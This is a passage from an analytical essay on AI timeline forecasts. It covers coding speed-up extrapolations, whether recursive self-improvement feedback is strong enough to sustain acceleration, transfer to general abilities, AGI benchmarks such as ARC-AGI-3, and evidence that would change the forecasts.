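Here u is today's speed-up in coding, U is the speed-up at which a company would have an automated coder, and d is the number of months the gain (the speed-up minus 1) takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

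| Speed-up in coding in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's newer trial | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | autumn 2027 |

The method's main attraction is that its dates depend only weakly on the size of today's gain. The top and bottom rows differ 75-fold in that gain, but their dates are only about two and a half years apart. The doubling time matters more. If it were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's own date would move from spring 2028 to early 2030.

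Kokotajlo bases his figure of five months partly on surveys at Anthropic, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. He argues that staff may exaggerate, but that this would distort the trend only if the exaggeration were growing. However, the two survey results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey.

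Another reader objected that making programmers faster is not the same as replacing them. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold speed-up is possible even if people still do 5% of the original work, and a company that fired its engineers would have no one to do that 5%. The reply on the blog was that AI will take over coding gradually, so the speed-up shows roughly how close it is to doing all of it. That seems right as long as the last few per cent of the work is similar in kind to the rest.

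The project also extrapolated revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue all gave nearly the same date. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the project concedes that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached it.

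Their comparison with the original scenario is more informative, because they can't change the scenario afterwards. By their own estimate, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### When progress sustains itself

An AI system that could do all AI research would not necessarily cause runaway progress. Each improvement makes the researchers more productive, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one is usually harder to find.

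Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, so that research effort per month grows in step with efficiency. Doubling efficiency then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the effort arrives twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

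2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain if the first doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

When r is above 1, progress speeds up until it meets some other limit. When r is below 1, progress slows down unless the company keeps adding chips.

The forecast behind *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling would take about 30% less time than the last. In the median case of the December 2025 model, if only research taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up in AI research would take 20% longer than the last, which is like an r of about 0.8. Successive doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

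The authors' central estimate is therefore that better taste alone would not sustain an acceleration. They still expect a fairly fast transition, because companies would also be adding chips and improving their coding. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and 60% within three years. In August the project lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast transition, because a better training method helps only after a company has spent time training a new model with it.

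### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback. They don't assume that research effort grows in step with efficiency. Instead they multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1:

r × (ECI points gained per unit of efficiency) × (research effort gained per ECI point) > 1

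They put r at about 1, because training efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For those points to double research effort in turn, each one has to raise it by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

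That conclusion depends heavily on r. The next table uses other estimates of efficiency growth that they cite and keeps their assumption that research effort tripled each year.

| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training at small scale | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training at the largest scale | 0.8 | 18% |
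| 3 times | Pre-training (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All of training | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But if AI has made research staff only 1.7 times as productive, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated, the gain is about 3% per point, which is too little in every row. The gain is probably not yet large enough, but the data can't rule out that it is.

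The 9% gain per point is also an average, and the gain has probably been rising. If the index rose evenly between February 2025 and April 2026, and the two staff surveys are accurate, the gain was nearly 15% per point in the second half of that period. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the feedback appears to be strengthening.

AI progress can be fast even when the feedback is below the critical level. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the feedback with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The critical level is 1, above which each improvement leads to further improvements that together exceed it. Feedback can pass this level before anyone notices an acceleration. In a simple version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, feedback at half the critical strength eventually doubles the growth rate of efficiency, as long as the supply of people and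 chips keeps growing at its usual pace. The roughly doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could therefore come from feedback that would fade if the company stopped adding chips.

Even feedback above the critical level may produce only a burst of progress. Amdahl's law applies to the cost of training too, so if AI greatly reduces only half of that cost, further savings soon have to come from the other half. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. And some new methods help only at a larger scale, so a company would have to buy more chips to benefit from them.

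Growing revenue could pay for those chips. Better models bring in more money, which buys more computing power and data, and these lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues left this loop out of their calculation because it is slower, but it could sustain an acceleration that research alone could not.

### From AI research to everything else

An acceleration could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy. The condition for self-sustaining progress in efficiency depends only on the first kind, so AI could keep getting better at AI research while improving much more slowly at other work. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, and expect the fastest gains in software, games and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

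The strongest argument for broad transfer is that an automated researcher could invent training methods that make its successors good at medicine or law without being good at either itself. Kokotajlo takes seriously that current models learn little from experience after training and need far more data than people do. But he thinks companies might automate nearly all AI research without fixing either weakness, and that the automated researchers would then soon find the fixes. He also points out that deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years.

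Cunningham and colleagues describe how a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. That algorithm would help with almost any kind of work.

A little early evidence suggests that judgement can improve along with coding. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests AI systems' research taste, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts. These results were unpublished in August. They came from tasks with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about harder judgements. METR's finding that models had improved to "borderline" at designing evaluations is better evidence of transfer from coding to judgement, because no program can mark that task.

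Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against this path to superintelligence in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people had to build applications and reorganise their work. They also reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will far surpass humans. People already work with computers and other tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are limited by human ability as much as chess is. For other tasks, they argue, much of the necessary knowledge comes from using a technology in the world, which is slow and sometimes dangerous.

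Part of this argument is about how quickly AI will affect the economy. That part could be right even if superintelligence arrived in 2029. A superintelligent system might design a drug in an afternoon, but trials in patients would still take years to show whether it was safe.

The part about feedback is a more direct challenge. A coding agent can make thousands of scored attempts in a day, while a city planner may wait ten years to find out whether a new railway was a good idea, so AI companies can't train a model on such decisions by trial and error. Human experts face the same problem, but they manage by learning a great deal from a few cases and from related fields. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether automated researchers would find a way for AI to learn as efficiently as people do. Nobody has shown that they would, and the agents that Epoch AI asked to reinvent a single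 recent training method fell well short.

Most experts seem to expect a much longer wait than Kokotajlo. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

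The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so one occupation where AI lags could delay the date by years. That explains some of the gap of about 20 years between the panel and Kokotajlo, though his milestone is stricter in another way, since AI must match the top experts. The institute has separately warned that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. The median forecast also gives no reason to expect slow transfer. Still, it is a useful counterweight to forecasts from a small group of people who talk to one another a lot.

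### Tests of generality

One reader complained that "virtually all cognitive tasks" is useless as a definition unless someone specifies what "virtually" means. The reader compared this to saying a spaceship travels at "almost" the speed of light, when reaching 99% is far harder than reaching 98%. Coding and AI research are also only two kinds of work, so a claim about generality needs separate tests.

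*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they can do. The performance levels start at "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, rise through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and end at "superhuman", better than everyone. A system can be at any of these levels in one field or in general.

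On this scheme, a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher are both narrow systems at or near the top level, so progress from the first to the second does not by itself make AI more general. The scheme also allows a general system to be far better at some tasks than the level it reaches on most. An AI could be superhuman at programming and merely competent overall, which is roughly what people who doubt that skills transfer broadly expect. *Levels of AGI* does not supply the tests needed to classify a system.

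*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, offers something closer to a test. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

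That zero is more useful than the total because it identifies an ability that people use in nearly every job but that short benchmark tasks hardly require. A model might make up for the lack by keeping notes, as coding agents do, but notes may be a poor substitute for the experience of someone who has spent five years on a project. The definition's scale also stops well short of superintelligence, since a score of 100% would mean an educated adult's abilities.

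ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well an agent learns something new. It consists of games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had two scores on ARC-AGI-3 from the same day. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the standard harness used for every company's model. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI claimed that the model had saturated the test. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

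The lower score is the right one for comparing models. The higher one shows what a model can do with good software around it, which is as legitimate as a person taking notes during a game. For generality, it matters more whether the same harness, unchanged, also helps on tasks that look nothing like these games. If it does, the 99.9% reflects a general ability to learn, but if OpenAI had to tune the harness for puzzles of this kind, its engineers did some of the learning.

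Either way, a rise from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with the view that current AI can't handle unfamiliar problems. It doesn't settle whether this ability transfers to other work, because the games give quick, clear feedback and companies can train their models on similar games. None of these tests covers work where feedback takes years.

### Evidence that would change the forecast

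Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected little evidence within a year about how fast AI would advance once it had automated coding. METR's investigation of Anthropic has since provided some but didn't resolve the main disagreements. In comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forum version of the August forecast, a reader asked which milestones would make Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates converge. Lifland named none, and agreed that the lack of convergence was "somewhat concerning".

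One candidate is an 80% time horizon of a working year, about 2,000 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours in early 2026, so reaching a working year would take nine more doublings, or three years at the recent pace. If a system reached that horizon and its developer still needed human engineers, Kokotajlo's April threshold would be wrong and the later dates would look more likely. If companies could do without their engineers well before a system reached that horizon, even his forecast would have been too slow.

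The order of the milestones can also be tested. If an AI system chose experiments as well as the best human researchers while people still had to write much of the code, that would be evidence against coding coming first, but not against superintelligence. It might suggest that superintelligence will arrive sooner, since taste in experiments was expected to be harder to automate than coding. Halstead drew this conclusion from P-Zero's preliminary results, reasoning that if human-level taste is near, human-level coding probably is too.

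A milestone that arrived with little effect would be more damaging to the case that these milestones lead to general superintelligence. If a company no longer needed its programmers but its models improved only slightly faster, a shortage of chips or ideas would be limiting progress, and a superhuman researcher might not help much either.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest measuring the strength of the feedback, using a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises research productivity. An AI company could give some teams a new model early and compare their progress with that of teams still using the old one. If each ECI point raised research output by well over 15%, a self-sustaining acceleration would be much more plausible, and repeating the trial at every release would show whether the figure was rising. A slowdown in chip supply would provide another test. If AI kept improving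 at the same pace through a year of flat computing power, the cause would have to be better research.

Evidence about transfer should come from work that companies find hard to train for. If AI research sped up again and models remained borderline at designing evaluations, the acceleration would look narrow. It would look much broader if the same models began to outperform experienced people at choosing which drug to test or which policy to adopt. The results of those choices would be judged years later, so if Kokotajlo's dates are right, much of this evidence would arrive after superintelligence.
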